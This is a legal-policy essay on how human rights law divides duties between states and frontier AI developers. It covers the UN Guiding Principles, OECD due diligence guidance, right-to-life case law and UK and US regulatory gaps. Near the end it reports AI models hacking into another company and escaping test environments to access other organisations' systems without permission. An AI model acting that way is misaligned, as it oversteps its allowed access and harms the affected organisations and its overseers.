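# What states and what AI developers must each do about the risks of frontier AI

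## What human rights law asks of states and of companies

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, the developers, train these models. Many more, the deployers, build them into products or use them in their own work. Some of the harm people fear from frontier AI could be impossible to repair, for example if a model helped someone build a biological weapon. Governments and developers disagree about whose job it is to prevent such harm.

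Under business and human rights law, a body of international standards on the harm that companies do to people's rights, states have a duty to protect people from harm by others, including companies. Companies have a separate responsibility to respect people's rights, which means avoiding harm and dealing with any harm they are involved in. The central text is the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, a set of 31 principles with commentary that the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in June 2011. The principles are older than today's AI models, but they cover all states and all companies, whatever their size or sector, so they cover AI developers.

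### The failed norms and Ruggie's mandate

Human rights treaties bind states. They leave companies largely to the national law of the places where they work, so a multinational can do serious harm in a country whose government is unable or unwilling to stop it. In 2003 a subcommission of the UN Commission on Human Rights, the predecessor of the Human Rights Council, proposed to close this gap by placing many of the duties that governments carry directly on companies. Its draft, known as the Norms, included duties ranging from not engaging in genocide or torture to ensuring equal opportunity, according to *John Ruggie and “The Norms”* (2006) on the legal blog Opinio Juris. The draft also proposed monitoring of firms and reparations for victims.

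The Commission did not take up the draft. In 2004 it said that it had never requested the Norms and that they had no legal standing. The next year it asked Secretary-General Kofi Annan to appoint a special representative on human rights and business for an initial two years (United Nations, 2006). Annan chose John Ruggie, a Harvard professor.

That interim report put an end to the Norms. Ruggie argued that no international human rights law binds companies, with the possible exception of international criminal law, and that the draft was therefore wrong to claim it merely restated existing law. Oxford Analytica's *Human rights/business report divides*, which summarises the argument, adds that nobody would have created Ruggie's post without the Norms. 3BL Media quotes Ruggie's complaint about the draft's "exaggerated legal claims and conceptual ambiguities". Amnesty International disagreed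 in its reply to Ruggie, calling the Norms an important benchmark and warning that standards built on consensus often sink to the lowest common denominator.

In the "Protect, Respect and Remedy" framework, developed under his mandate, Ruggie gave states and companies different kinds of obligation instead of continuing to look for one list of duties they could share. Under the framework, both should also remedy harm that still occurs.

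### What states must do

Under Principle 1, a state must take appropriate steps to protect people in its territory or jurisdiction from abuse by third parties, including steps to prevent, investigate, punish and redress that abuse. The United Nations describes this duty in the commentary as a standard of conduct. A state breaches its obligations if it fails to take appropriate steps, or if a company's act counts in law as the state's own, but not simply because a company has hurt someone. States generally have discretion over which steps to take.

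Principle 3 narrows the discretion somewhat. A state should enforce the laws that require companies to respect rights, periodically review whether those laws are adequate, and fill any gaps. It should also give companies guidance and encourage them, or where appropriate require them, to report how they deal with their effects on people's rights. The commentary recommends "a smart mix" of mandatory and voluntary measures. For frontier AI, the periodic review is probably the most demanding of these duties, because a law written for one year's models can miss dangers that the next year's models bring.

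There is also a gap when a developer and its users are in different countries. According to the commentary on Principle 2, international human rights law generally neither requires nor forbids states to regulate what their companies do abroad, though some treaty bodies recommend it. Frontier developers are based in a few countries but have users almost everywhere. Peru, for example, owes its residents protection from harm by a model trained in California but has little power over the developer, while the United States has that power but no clear duty to people in Peru.

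Under Principle 5, states should exercise adequate oversight when they contract with companies, or legislate for them, to provide services that may affect people's rights. According to the commentary, states "do not relinquish" their obligations when they privatise such a service. A government that hires a firm to run a prison, for example, is still responsible for how the guards treat the prisoners. The contract or statute should make clear that the firm has to respect human rights, and the state should provide for independent monitoring.

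### What companies should do

Under Principle 11, a company should avoid infringing people's rights and address any harm it is involved in. This responsibility exists whether or not the state meets its own obligations. It also goes beyond compliance with national law, so a company can obey every law in a country with weak laws and still fall short.

How much a company has to do depends on its connection to the harm. Principles 13 and 19 distinguish between causing harm, contributing to it, and being directly linked to it through a business relationship. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, applies this distinction to AI through examples of invented companies in its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026).

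Company V trains a generative model partly on its users' private data without properly telling them, and lets the model leak the data in its outputs. V causes the harm to their privacy, so it should stop and make amends. Company X sells software that monitors workers and can flag those who often criticise their employer. The buyer, a warehouse operator with a reported record of unlawful union busting, uses it to dismiss people it suspects of organising. In the OECD's analysis, X contributes to the harm because the software's intended use was likely to hurt people, the product lacked sufficient safeguards, and the customer's record made harm more likely. Company Y buys labelled images for a skin cancer detector from a supplier whose workers suffer psychological harm from what they have to look at. Y is only directly linked to that harm, but it can become a contributor if it keeps buying and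 does nothing about the harm.

The most useful case for frontier AI is a variation on Company X in which a university obtains the same monitoring software for a study of productivity, then uses it on its own staff without their consent. The OECD does not count X as a contributor here, because neither the reported use nor the customer gave it reason to expect harm. A developer whose model a stranger has misused would find it harder to make this argument, because a general-purpose model has no single intended use and the OECD tells companies to take account of reasonably foreseeable misuse. If a developer's own tests have shown that a model can help with cyberattacks, the developer could hardly call such an attack unforeseeable. Failing to test would not excuse the developer either, since looking for potential harm is part of its responsibility.

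A company that contributes to harm should end its contribution and use its leverage to reduce any harm that remains. The Guiding Principles define leverage as the ability to change the wrongful practices of whoever is doing the harm. If the company is only directly linked to the harm, the right response depends on its leverage, the severity of the abuse, how crucial the relationship is to its business, and whether ending the relationship would itself hurt people. A company without enough leverage should look for ways to gain more, and if it can't, it should consider ending the relationship.

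The OECD suggests that a company can still apply pressure after a sale by restricting services that the system needs, such as updates or servers. This works for a model that customers reach through the developer's own computers, but not for an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The developer cannot recall or control an open-weight model after release, so it has to use most of its leverage beforehand.

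Principles 17 to 21 describe human rights due diligence, the continuing process by which a company finds, prevents, tracks and reports the harm it may do to people's rights. Unlike ordinary corporate risk management, it focuses on risks to people, including people outside the company, even when those risks pose no financial risk to the company. The company first assesses actual and potential harm, drawing on expert knowledge and consulting the people it may affect. It should do this before a new activity, before a major decision such as a product launch, and at intervals afterwards. It then acts on the findings, giving someone the authority and budget to do so, and tracks whether the response worked, using feedback from inside and outside the company. It also communicates what it has done, in enough detail for others to judge whether the response was adequate. Where the risk of harm is severe,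 the United Nations expects formal reporting and notes that independent verification can make the reports more credible.

Under Principle 24, a company that cannot address every harm at once should start with the most severe harms and those that delay would make irreparable. This rule suits frontier AI rather well. A company that has carried out due diligence should not assume that this frees it from liability.

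### Remedy

Remedy means putting right a harm, whether through courts, regulators or a company's own complaint and compensation process. Under Principle 22, a company that has caused or contributed to harm should provide for a remedy or cooperate in one. A company that is only directly linked to the harm may help, but the responsibility to respect human rights does not require it to provide the remedy itself. Victims of a misuse may therefore have a claim on the developer under the Guiding Principles only if the developer contributed to the misuse, rather than merely having a link to it.

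Principle 25 puts the larger burden on the state, which must ensure that victims of abuse in its territory or jurisdiction have access to an effective remedy. According to the commentary, the duty to protect can become "weak or even meaningless" without such steps. A company's complaint process can be quicker for some people, but the company should not use it to keep them out of court.

The commentary defines remedy broadly, to include compensation, apologies, fines, criminal penalties, injunctions and guarantees that the harm will not happen again. For the worst outcomes people fear from frontier AI, an injunction that stops a release would be much more useful than damages awarded afterwards.

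### Duties that neither cancel nor transfer

Under these texts, neither states nor companies can excuse their own failures by pointing to the other. A developer cannot defend releasing a dangerous model on the ground that no law prohibited it, because its responsibility never depended on the law. According to the commentary on Principle 11, the responsibility of companies "does not diminish" the obligations of states, so a government cannot treat published safety frameworks, which are the developers' plans for limiting severe risks, as fulfilling its own duty.

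The second consequence is that a state keeps its duty when it hands over the task. The clearest authority is Principle 5, which covers services that a state commissions or legislates for. A statute appointing private auditors to check frontier models would come close to that description. A government that leaves testing to the developers has usually not privatised anything, because it never did the testing itself. It answers instead under Principles 1 and 3 for whether it took appropriate steps and looked for gaps in its laws. The result is much the same, though Principles 1 and 3 give the state more room to argue that its steps were appropriate. In both cases, the state delegates a task it is answerable for to a private body, sometimes the company it regulates.

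According to the OECD, each company should likewise do its part and not shift its responsibility to other companies. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights says in *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025) that firms may use AI tools as a starting point for screening their business partners for human rights compliance, but cannot outsource the responsibility.

A state may still delegate most of the testing to developers, perhaps because they know their models best. But it remains responsible for whether that arrangement protects people, so it needs a way to check.

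### The objection that a responsibility is not law

The main criticism of the Guiding Principles is that a "responsibility" is not binding. The wording supports this, since states "must" protect human rights under Principle 1, whereas companies "should" respect them under Principle 11. The Guiding Principles also state that they create no new obligations in international law, and that the responsibility to respect is distinct from legal liability, which remains largely a matter for national law. A company that ignores them entirely may suffer only some damage to its reputation. Amnesty's warning about consensus therefore seems apt, as governments could agree on the document partly because it contained no requirements for companies that a court could enforce.

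Ruggie's defenders can reply that the Commission had already denied the Norms legal standing, so they would not have bound companies either. They can also point to Principle 3, under which states should turn the expectation into law where appropriate, as several have done. In 2017 France passed a law requiring large companies to carry out due diligence, and Germany and Norway passed their own due diligence laws in 2021. The European Union followed with a directive on corporate sustainability due diligence, which entered into force on 25 July 2024. The European Commission says the directive requires the companies it covers to identify and address harm to human rights and the environment inside and outside Europe.

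The EU has since cut the directive back through *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026), which is now in force. The old version would have covered EU companies with more than 1,000 employees and a worldwide turnover above €450 million. The new thresholds are 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion (Clifford Chance, 2026). The amendment also removes the EU-wide civil liability regime, under which victims could have sued on common terms. National authorities can still impose penalties of up to 3% of worldwide turnover (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026). Member states have until 26 July 2028 to write the rules into national law, and, according to the Belgian law firm Eubelius, companies must comply from 26 July 2029. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports sharp criticism from civil society but notes that the deal largely kept a risk-based approach across the full supply chain.

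The statutes therefore answer the objection only in part. They show that a legislature can turn an expectation into law, but the European episode shows that it can also weaken that law before it binds any company. The thresholds also suit AI poorly because they measure company size, whereas under the commentary on Principle 14 the severity of harm counts whatever the company's size. The directive would not cover an independent European laboratory with a few hundred staff, however dangerous its models were. For a company from outside the EU, the test is turnover within the Union, so whether the directive covers an American developer depends on its European sales. Laws written for AI, such as the EU's AI Act, have to cover most of what general due diligence law leaves out.

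### What the UN and the OECD have said about AI

Official guidance on AI under the Guiding Principles is recent and covers frontier developers unevenly. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, an expert body that reports to the Human Rights Council, drew on more than 75 written submissions to examine how states and companies buy and deploy AI systems made by others. Its report deals mainly with "narrow AI", meaning systems built for specific tasks, and does not directly cover development. However, the Working Group adds that states' duty to protect human rights and companies' responsibility to respect them apply at every stage of an AI system's life.

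The Working Group's findings about deployers are still useful because they show how responsibility can get lost between companies. Spain's football league, for example, was fined over the alleged lack of a data protection assessment before biometric identification systems were installed in stadiums. It contested the fine, arguing that it was not responsible for processing the data. The Working Group found that complex value chains make it unclear who answers for harm, and that companies find it harder to meet their responsibility when others pass accountability down the chain to them. It also found that public buyers are at a disadvantage because they have less technical knowledge than their suppliers and little time to question suppliers' claims.

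The Working Group recommends that states ensure independent oversight of AI systems, prohibit the deployment of systems that cannot comply with human rights standards, and shift the burden of proof in cases of AI-related harm from victims to businesses and public authorities. These recommendations would suit frontier AI reasonably well, but the evidence behind them comes from welfare systems, hiring software and facial recognition, so treating the report as a finding about frontier models would overstate what it shows.

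The OECD's guidance comes closer. The OECD published it on 19 February 2026, as Petterson notes in *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. It covers the whole chain, from suppliers of data, computing power and money to the companies that design, develop and operate AI systems and those that use them, except for the mining and manufacture behind the hardware, which come under separate guidance. According to the OECD, all its members, 17 partner governments and the EU back it. The guidance's six steps follow the Guiding Principles closely.

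| OECD step | Guiding Principles | Examples for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Embed responsible conduct in policy and management | 15, 16 | Make senior managers responsible; plan for failures |
| Identify and assess harm | 17, 18 | Review test results; look for foreseeable misuse; consult people at risk |
| Cease, prevent and mitigate harm | 19 | Attack the system on purpose to find weaknesses; secure the trained parameters; release in stages |
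| Track results | 20 | Monitor performance in use; record incidents and share what they reveal |
| Communicate | 21 | Publish significant risks and the process for handling incidents |
| Provide or cooperate in remedy | 22 | Repair harm that the company caused or contributed to |

Some of the OECD's advice is clearly aimed at frontier developers. A company that doubts it can safely train a model at the planned scale could train a smaller one first. If severe harm is happening or significant harm is imminent, the OECD considers it important that the company responsibly stop development and deployment until it can manage the risk. The OECD's examples of high-risk uses include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

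However, the guidance is voluntary. The OECD describes its approach as "risk-agnostic", leaving each company to identify its own priorities, and treats due diligence as a standard of improvement rather than perfection. This approach suits a manufacturer with thousands of suppliers better than an AI developer that may get only one chance to prevent a dangerous capability from spreading. Because the guidance is written for companies, it also gives governments little help in deciding which checks to carry out themselves.

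### Three safety functions

That last question is easier to answer one safety function at a time. A safety function is a single task in managing risk, such as setting a limit, running a test or stopping a release. Three safety functions appear in nearly every proposal for governing frontier AI, and each has a counterpart in the Guiding Principles.

Evaluation is testing a model to learn what dangerous things it can do and how it behaves. It corresponds to the assessment of potential harm under Principle 18, which should start before a launch and continue after it. The OECD adds that companies should also check their testing tools, since a faulty measure can make a dangerous model look safe. Evaluation also gives states information about a model's capabilities, without which they can hardly judge which preventive steps are appropriate.

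Incident response covers detecting, reporting, containing and investigating a harmful or nearly harmful event, and repairing any damage. The duties of states and companies overlap most here, since Principle 1 requires the state to investigate and redress abuse and Principle 22 expects the company to help repair harm it caused. The OECD recommends drawing up a plan before deployment that sets out which events call for action, who sits on the response team and who makes which decisions. A suspended model that has proved capable of harm should have to meet a high bar before it is put back into use.

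Downstream monitoring means tracking how a model is used, and with what effects, after its release. Under Principle 20, a company should track whether its precautions work, and the OECD suggests checking who the customers are, monitoring their use of the system and supporting outside researchers who study its effects. The developer often sees only part of this. It may see what customers type into a model on its own servers but not what they do with the answers, and it may see nothing once people run a downloaded copy on their own machines. A hospital, a bank or a public authority may be the first to notice the harm, and each has its own duty or responsibility to act on it.

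## The case that states must set and enforce the limits

Under the Guiding Principles, states largely choose how to protect people, and a company's responsibility is not legally binding. Some who want governments to set and enforce limits on frontier AI therefore look to the right to life for a firmer basis. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI, because nobody can rule out that it might cause human extinction.

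### From the right to life to a duty to regulate

The argument starts from the right to life, which Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects for everyone. Most states have joined the Covenant, and the European and American human rights conventions contain similar articles. If a government's own AI system killed people unlawfully, the government would be directly responsible. A private developer, as Druzin and colleagues accept, currently has no obligation under international human rights law to guard against such deaths.

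The right to life also requires states to protect people from threats to their lives, whether from criminals, companies or floods. The European Court of Human Rights has applied this duty to a natural disaster in Russia, and Druzin and colleagues infer that it would also apply to an AI system that had escaped human control. On this view, states must regulate private developers because human rights treaties do not bind those developers directly.

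The last step deals with uncertainty. Scientists agree that some risks exist, accept others as possible without knowing how likely they are, and disagree about whether others exist at all. Druzin and colleagues place extinction through AI among the disputed risks, to which they apply the precautionary principle from environmental law. Under its best-known version, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, states facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures.

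Druzin and colleagues argue that this principle is now part of general international law and shapes what the right to life requires. If they are right, states must assess the danger from AI, regulate developers and hold them to account for harm, even while experts disagree about whether the danger is real. They do not specify what form the regulation should take.

### The Human Rights Committee on private threats

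*General comment No. 36*, adopted by the UN Human Rights Committee in 2018, gives good support for the view that states' duty to protect life covers threats from companies. The Committee, the expert body that monitors the Covenant, says states must adopt laws or other measures to protect life from all reasonably foreseeable threats, including those from private persons and entities. Its examples include protecting people from terrorist groups and continuously supervising private hospitals, transport companies and security firms. The Committee also says a state can breach this duty even if nobody dies.

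Some of the duties of states concern dangers close to those people fear from frontier AI. States must take all necessary measures to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction, including to non-state actors. When necessary, they should also have contingency plans for massive cyberattacks that disrupt essential services. A government that knew a model could help an amateur make a pathogen and did nothing would struggle to show that it had taken all necessary measures, even though the model is not itself a weapon.

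The general comment is an influential interpretation of the Covenant, but it is not binding. The Committee expects only reasonable measures that do not place a disproportionate burden on the state, and it mentions the precautionary approach only in a paragraph on the environment.

The UN Human Rights Committee goes further on harm abroad than the commentary on the Guiding Principles does. It says a state must ensure that activities on its territory, including those of companies based there, respect the right to life of people elsewhere if the effect on them is direct and reasonably foreseeable. Under this reading, the United States would have a duty to people in Peru whom a Californian model endangers. Northeastern University School of Law's *UN Human Rights Committee Clarifies, Expands Guidance on Right to Life* (2018) notes that this arguably expands the usual test of whether a state has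 power or effective control over the person.

The two countries with the most leading developers can both resist this reading. The United States has long maintained that the Covenant does not apply outside its territory, and China signed it in 1998 but has not ratified it. Druzin and colleagues can reply that the right to life is also part of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. But that does not settle how far abroad the customary duty extends.

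### The rubbish tip at Ümraniye

The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004) is the most useful authority on what supervision should involve in detail. From the early 1970s, several districts of Istanbul dumped household waste at a site in Ümraniye under the city council's authority, and a slum grew up around it. In May 1991 a committee of experts reported to a local court that the tip had no means of preventing a methane explosion. The councils responsible received the report that month, but the city council applied to have it set aside and the next year opposed an attempt by Ümraniye's mayor to close the tip. On 28 April 1993 the methane exploded, and the refuse buried about ten homes. Thirty-nine people died, including nine close relatives of Maşallah Öneryıldız, who brought the case.

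The Court held that the duty to protect life applies to any activity, public or not, in which the right to life may be at stake, and especially to dangerous industrial activities. It was not persuaded by the Turkish government's warning against stretching the right so far that merely living near an airport or a nuclear power station could amount to a violation. For dangerous industrial activities, the state needs regulations that fit the activity and its level of risk, and that govern its licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision. The regulations must also provide procedures for identifying shortcomings and errors. The Court particularly emphasized the public's right to information.

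Turkey had safety regulations for waste sites, but the tip did not meet them, and the country had no coherent system of supervision to make anyone comply. A state can therefore breach its duty even when its written rules are good, if it does not enforce them.

If training and releasing a frontier model counts as a dangerous activity, a government that relies on voluntary testing falls well short of the Court's list. But the case differs from frontier AI in important ways. The Turkish authorities had set up the tip themselves, and they knew or ought to have known of a "real and immediate risk" to particular people. The Court also thought that a gas-extraction system could have been effective without diverting too much public money, and it accepted that the state should not bear an impossible or disproportionate burden. Nobody has an equivalent of that system for a highly capable model that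 pursues goals its developer did not intend.

The comparison works better for dangers that tests have already revealed. If a government institute finds that a model can help an attacker cause mass casualties, the government is in much the same position as the Istanbul councils after May 1991.

### The climate opinion and the reach of precaution

The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states and gives legal opinions to the United Nations, issued the opinion *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* in 2025. It is not binding, but Simmons & Simmons' *The ICJ's Climate Change Advisory Opinion* (2025) describes it as authoritative guidance on existing obligations.

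The Court found that states must act with due diligence to prevent significant harm to the environment. This requires rules for both public and private operators, with effective enforcement and monitoring. A state may be responsible for failing to take the "necessary regulatory and legislative measures" to limit private emissions, according to a later passage quoted in a University of Auckland commentary. According to the commentary, relatively little of the opinion concerns private actors.

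Much of the Court's reasoning would also apply to AI. The Court assesses risk by both the probability and the severity of harm, so a very severe harm can call for more care even if it is less likely. It also requires states to actively seek the scientific information they need to assess a risk. Otherwise, a government could avoid its duty by never testing a model and then pleading ignorance.

On precaution, the International Court of Justice agreed with an earlier ruling by the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea that a state fails to act with due diligence if it disregards plausible indications of a potential risk. Druzin and colleagues also rely on the tribunal's ruling. But the Court added that precaution guides states "where applicable", and it was discussing environmental harm throughout. It also had the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which it treated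 as the best available science. No body of evidence on extinction through AI is as widely accepted.

Druzin and colleagues cite some sources in their footnotes that undercut their argument. A World Trade Organization panel observed in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a principle of general or customary international law. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst argued in 2007 that, in general international law, the principle applies only to the environment. Lawyers also disagree about whether it obliges states to act or only justifies them if they do. The weaker version is much easier to defend and would help a government whose AI rules faced a trade complaint, but it would not force a reluctant government to make any rules.

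The legal case that states must set and enforce limits is strong for AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons, but weak for extinction through loss of control over AI. A government can hardly call the first two risks unforeseeable, so its duty to protect life covers them even without the precautionary principle. The argument about extinction depends on applying that principle well outside environmental law, which no international court appears to have done for AI.

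### Who decides which risks to accept

There is also a democratic argument for states setting the limits. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs from three parties on the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, concludes that decisions about which risks society should accept "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". Tests can help show how much a model would assist an attacker, but how much of that danger to accept in return for faster medical research is a value judgement. A developer that sets its own threshold makes that judgement for everyone, including people who have never used its products and cannot vote out its board.

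The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, is one of the best-known government bodies for testing frontier models. It is not a regulator, and it depends on developers' voluntary cooperation. As the MPs point out, AISI therefore has no assurance that it will see new models before their release or hear about incidents, or that anyone will act if it disagrees with a developer about a model's safety. The last of these problems is probably the most serious, because a developer could release a model that AISI had judged too dangerous.

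The report identifies ten gaps in the UK's framework. Most correspond fairly closely to something the courts or the Human Rights Committee expect of states, although none of these bodies was writing about frontier AI.

| Gap in the UK framework | Closest legal expectation | Source of the expectation |
|---|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harms and risk thresholds | Rules that fit the level of risk to life | European Court of Human Rights |
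| No statutory power to obtain access to models | Actively pursuing the information needed to assess a risk | International Court of Justice |
| No independent verification of safety claims | Continuous supervision of private entities | UN Human Rights Committee |
| Too little control over training, containment and use before release | Rules on setting up, operation and security | European Court of Human Rights |
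| No proof of safety required before release | Licensing of dangerous activities | European Court of Human Rights |
| No mandatory incident reporting | Procedures for identifying shortcomings and errors | European Court of Human Rights |
| No power to restrict or halt deployment | Effective enforcement against private operators | International Court of Justice |
| Too few safeguards for irreversible release | Precaution, where it applies | International Court of Justice |
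| Inadequate liability and redress | Effective remedies and reparation for victims | UN Human Rights Committee |
| Too little protection for whistleblowers | No direct counterpart | None |

The MPs do not think one law would fill all ten gaps. They suggest that the UK may need targeted legislation, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention.

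The democratic argument and the human rights argument can conflict, because voters may accept a risk that the state has a duty to prevent. Before the explosion at Ümraniye, Turkish governments had repeatedly granted amnesties for illegal housing, and Öneryıldız claimed that politicians saw the slums as a source of votes. The European Court of Human Rights left Turkey a wide choice of housing policies but did not let it leave people living beside a rubbish tip that it knew could explode. Elected governments may decide how much risk to accept, provided they guarantee everyone a minimum level of protection.

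### Whether the risk is certain enough

Critics of regulation argue that it would sacrifice known benefits to prevent a speculative harm. The legal scholar John McGinnis, whom Druzin and colleagues quote, sees "an overwhelming case" against regulating AI for existential risk at present and would wait until regulators know more. The legal version of this objection relies on *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), in which the European Court of Human Rights asked whether the authorities knew or ought to have known of a real and immediate risk to a particular person's life. The risk of extinction at some unknown date does not fit this test well.

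Druzin and colleagues reply that *Osman* concerned police protection for individuals, whereas the UN Human Rights Committee requires only that a threat be reasonably foreseeable. They cite a case in which Torres Strait Islanders complained that Australia had failed to protect them from climate change, and the Committee considered threats to life 10 to 15 years away. But the Committee found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to act, so the case supports their argument less than they suggest. A distant threat can count, but a state can also use the distance to excuse not having acted yet.

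A better reply is that waiting for proof makes sense when people can correct a mistake afterwards, but nobody could correct extinction. Even Cass Sunstein, the American legal scholar whose criticism of the precautionary principle McGinnis draws on, accepts the principle for potential catastrophes when nobody can assign them a probability. In such cases he favours a large margin of safety, though he would still have regulators choose the least costly means.

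AI may also save lives, and UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, encourages states to use it to improve health and protect the right to life. A long delay could therefore lead to deaths too. This makes the uncertain risk of extinction a much stronger reason for fairly light measures, such as incident reporting and a power to stop a release in an emergency, than for a ban. Druzin and colleagues suggest that states should keep AI products off the market until developers fully understand their potential adverse effects, but no general-purpose model could meet that standard. In a 2010 dispute over pulp mills on the River Uruguay, the International Court of Justice also declined to treat a precautionary approach as reversing the burden of proof.

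The objection is weak when applied to more immediate dangers. The Commons committee cites the head of MI5, the UK's domestic security service, on rogue actors' interest in using AI for biological weapons. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI, a leading American developer, has confirmed that its models hacked into another company, Hugging Face, in July 2026. Governments can still debate the right response, but they cannot claim that such incidents were unforeseeable.

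### States without a leading developer

Most countries have no leading developer to regulate. On 6 December 2026 the UK's business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, gave a similar reason for rejecting a law that would require independent testing of advanced models. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), he argued that British law could do little to constrain an industry concentrated in the United States and China. He also warned that Britain could lose access to foreign models if it acted alone, including the technology it needs to deal with AI's security risks.

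The government prefers to seek common safeguards through the UK's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies. Its plans include a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The day before Reynolds spoke, Blaise Metreweli, head of the UK's foreign intelligence service, MI6, called for independent evaluation to become an established requirement. She compared it to safety assessment in aviation and pharmaceuticals and wanted it to cover open-weight models too. She contrasted the more than £2 trillion spent on AI worldwide each year with AISI's £80 million.

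A state still has a duty to protect people from the risks of frontier AI even if no developer is based there. The UN Human Rights Committee expects states to protect people from foreign corporations operating on their territory, and a government can set conditions for selling a product in its country even if a company designed it elsewhere. On climate change, the International Court of Justice expects more from states with greater capabilities. By that standard, the UK should do more than most countries because it already has an institute that can test frontier models.

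Reynolds's worry about access is still reasonable, particularly for small countries that a developer could easily leave out. It is less convincing for the UK, where a testing requirement would partly make compulsory what some developers already do voluntarily. The worry also applies to only some of the ten gaps, since protecting whistleblowers and requiring developers to report incidents would not delay a release. Avoiding regulation does not guarantee access either, because a foreign developer's home government can cut it off, as the United States showed in June 2026.

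The objection is hardest to answer for open-weight models. The Commons committee acknowledges that Chinese developers increasingly release these models, which are easy to adopt and difficult to control. A British law could keep them out of products sold in Britain but could not stop a criminal from downloading one. To prevent that, the UK needs other governments to act. The International Court of Justice's approach to climate change would be a sensible model. Under it, states do not have to conclude treaties, but they must make good-faith efforts to agree on collective action and cannot treat their own contribution as entirely voluntary. The G20 plan would count as such an effort, though it would not replace measures that the UK can take alone. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has left open the option of introducing protections before the international talks conclude.

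### States that buy and promote AI

Governments also have their own interests in AI, because they buy AI systems, sometimes for their armed forces, and want the industry to grow. The committee of MPs that asks for stronger rules also cites estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion to British output each year. In the United States, President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI safety, and his own order described existing policies as barriers to American innovation. Governments with these interests may well set weak limits or enforce them weakly.

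Istanbul's city council was responsible for the rubbish tip at Ümraniye, had its own reasons to keep it open, and resisted the people who tried to close it. The European Court of Human Rights found that the authorities had a stronger duty to protect the residents because they had set up and authorised the site.

A conflict of interest is a good reason to separate the officials who promote AI from those who enforce the limits, and to let courts and parliaments check both. Leaving the limits to developers would not solve the problem, because they have an even more direct interest in releasing their models. But independence is not enough by itself. Independent experts identified the danger at the Ümraniye tip, the prime minister's Environment Office urged the councils to fix it, and the local mayor went to court. The tip was still operating when it exploded, almost two years after the experts'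 report. An institute like AISI could face the same problem if it can warn about a model but cannot stop its release.

### Power without published rules

The United States has shown that a government can stop a release, but also that it can do so without clear rules. In June 2026 it placed export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two models from Anthropic. According to Forlini, this effectively took them off the market, and the government then worked with the company to strengthen security before the models became available. Export controls are poorly suited to this because they exist to restrict what leaves a country, not to establish whether a model is safe.

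On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that gave officials 60 days to create a framework for testing frontier models. Developers can give the government a model up to 30 days before its public release. The order states that the framework is not a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement. When officials reviewed a draft of the framework with AI companies on 4 August, the White House had no plans to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

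The leaked details are not reassuring. The framework reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but according to a source cited in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026), it does not clearly define either term. The director of the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency, decides which models qualify, and the benchmarks for that decision may be classified. The framework appears to exclude open-weight models, and smaller developers fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".

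The government has good reason to keep secret its exact tests of whether models can help with biological weapons, because publishing them could give attackers ideas and let developers train their models to pass. But this does not justify withholding which models the framework covers, what level of danger is too high or who can overrule a developer. Voters need this information to judge the limits. The European Court of Human Rights similarly emphasised the public's right to information about dangerous activities, because people need it to assess the risks they face.

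Combining a voluntary framework with export controls is also unfair to developers. A company may decline the test, but it knows that the government has already taken a competitor's models off the market by other means. Congress could fix much of this with a statute that sets out the grounds for stopping a release, requires the government to give reasons, and lets the developer challenge the decision in court. The details of the most dangerous tests could stay classified.

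## The case that developers should police themselves

Congress has passed no such statute, and President Trump still opposes federal legislation, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump thinks AI companies should police themselves. Another reason for this view, besides a dislike of regulation, is that frontier developers have several advantages that no government can easily match.

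### What developers can do that states cannot

Developers know their models best. Their staff choose the training data, see new abilities appear during training and can examine a model's inner workings, which outsiders rarely can. Trump told reporters the models are so complex that outsiders would find it very hard to get into them.

Developers can also act faster than legislatures. A company can add a safeguard to a model on its own servers within days, while a law can take years and may be out of date by the time it passes. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said that advances in the technology had helped make a House AI task force's earlier proposals obsolete. But he also blamed a lack of consensus, which is a problem with Congress rather than with laws in general.

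Developers control their systems from the first day of training, while a government that tests finished models gets involved late. Some of the harm so far has come from models still in testing. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and accessed other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI have disclosed similar incidents. Requiring a licence for public release would not prevent a hack that happens before the developer applies for one.

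Finally, a developer operates in many countries. A filter on its servers in California protects people in Peru as soon as it is switched on, without Peru having to pass a law. Open-weight models are an exception, because users can remove the safeguards from their own copies.

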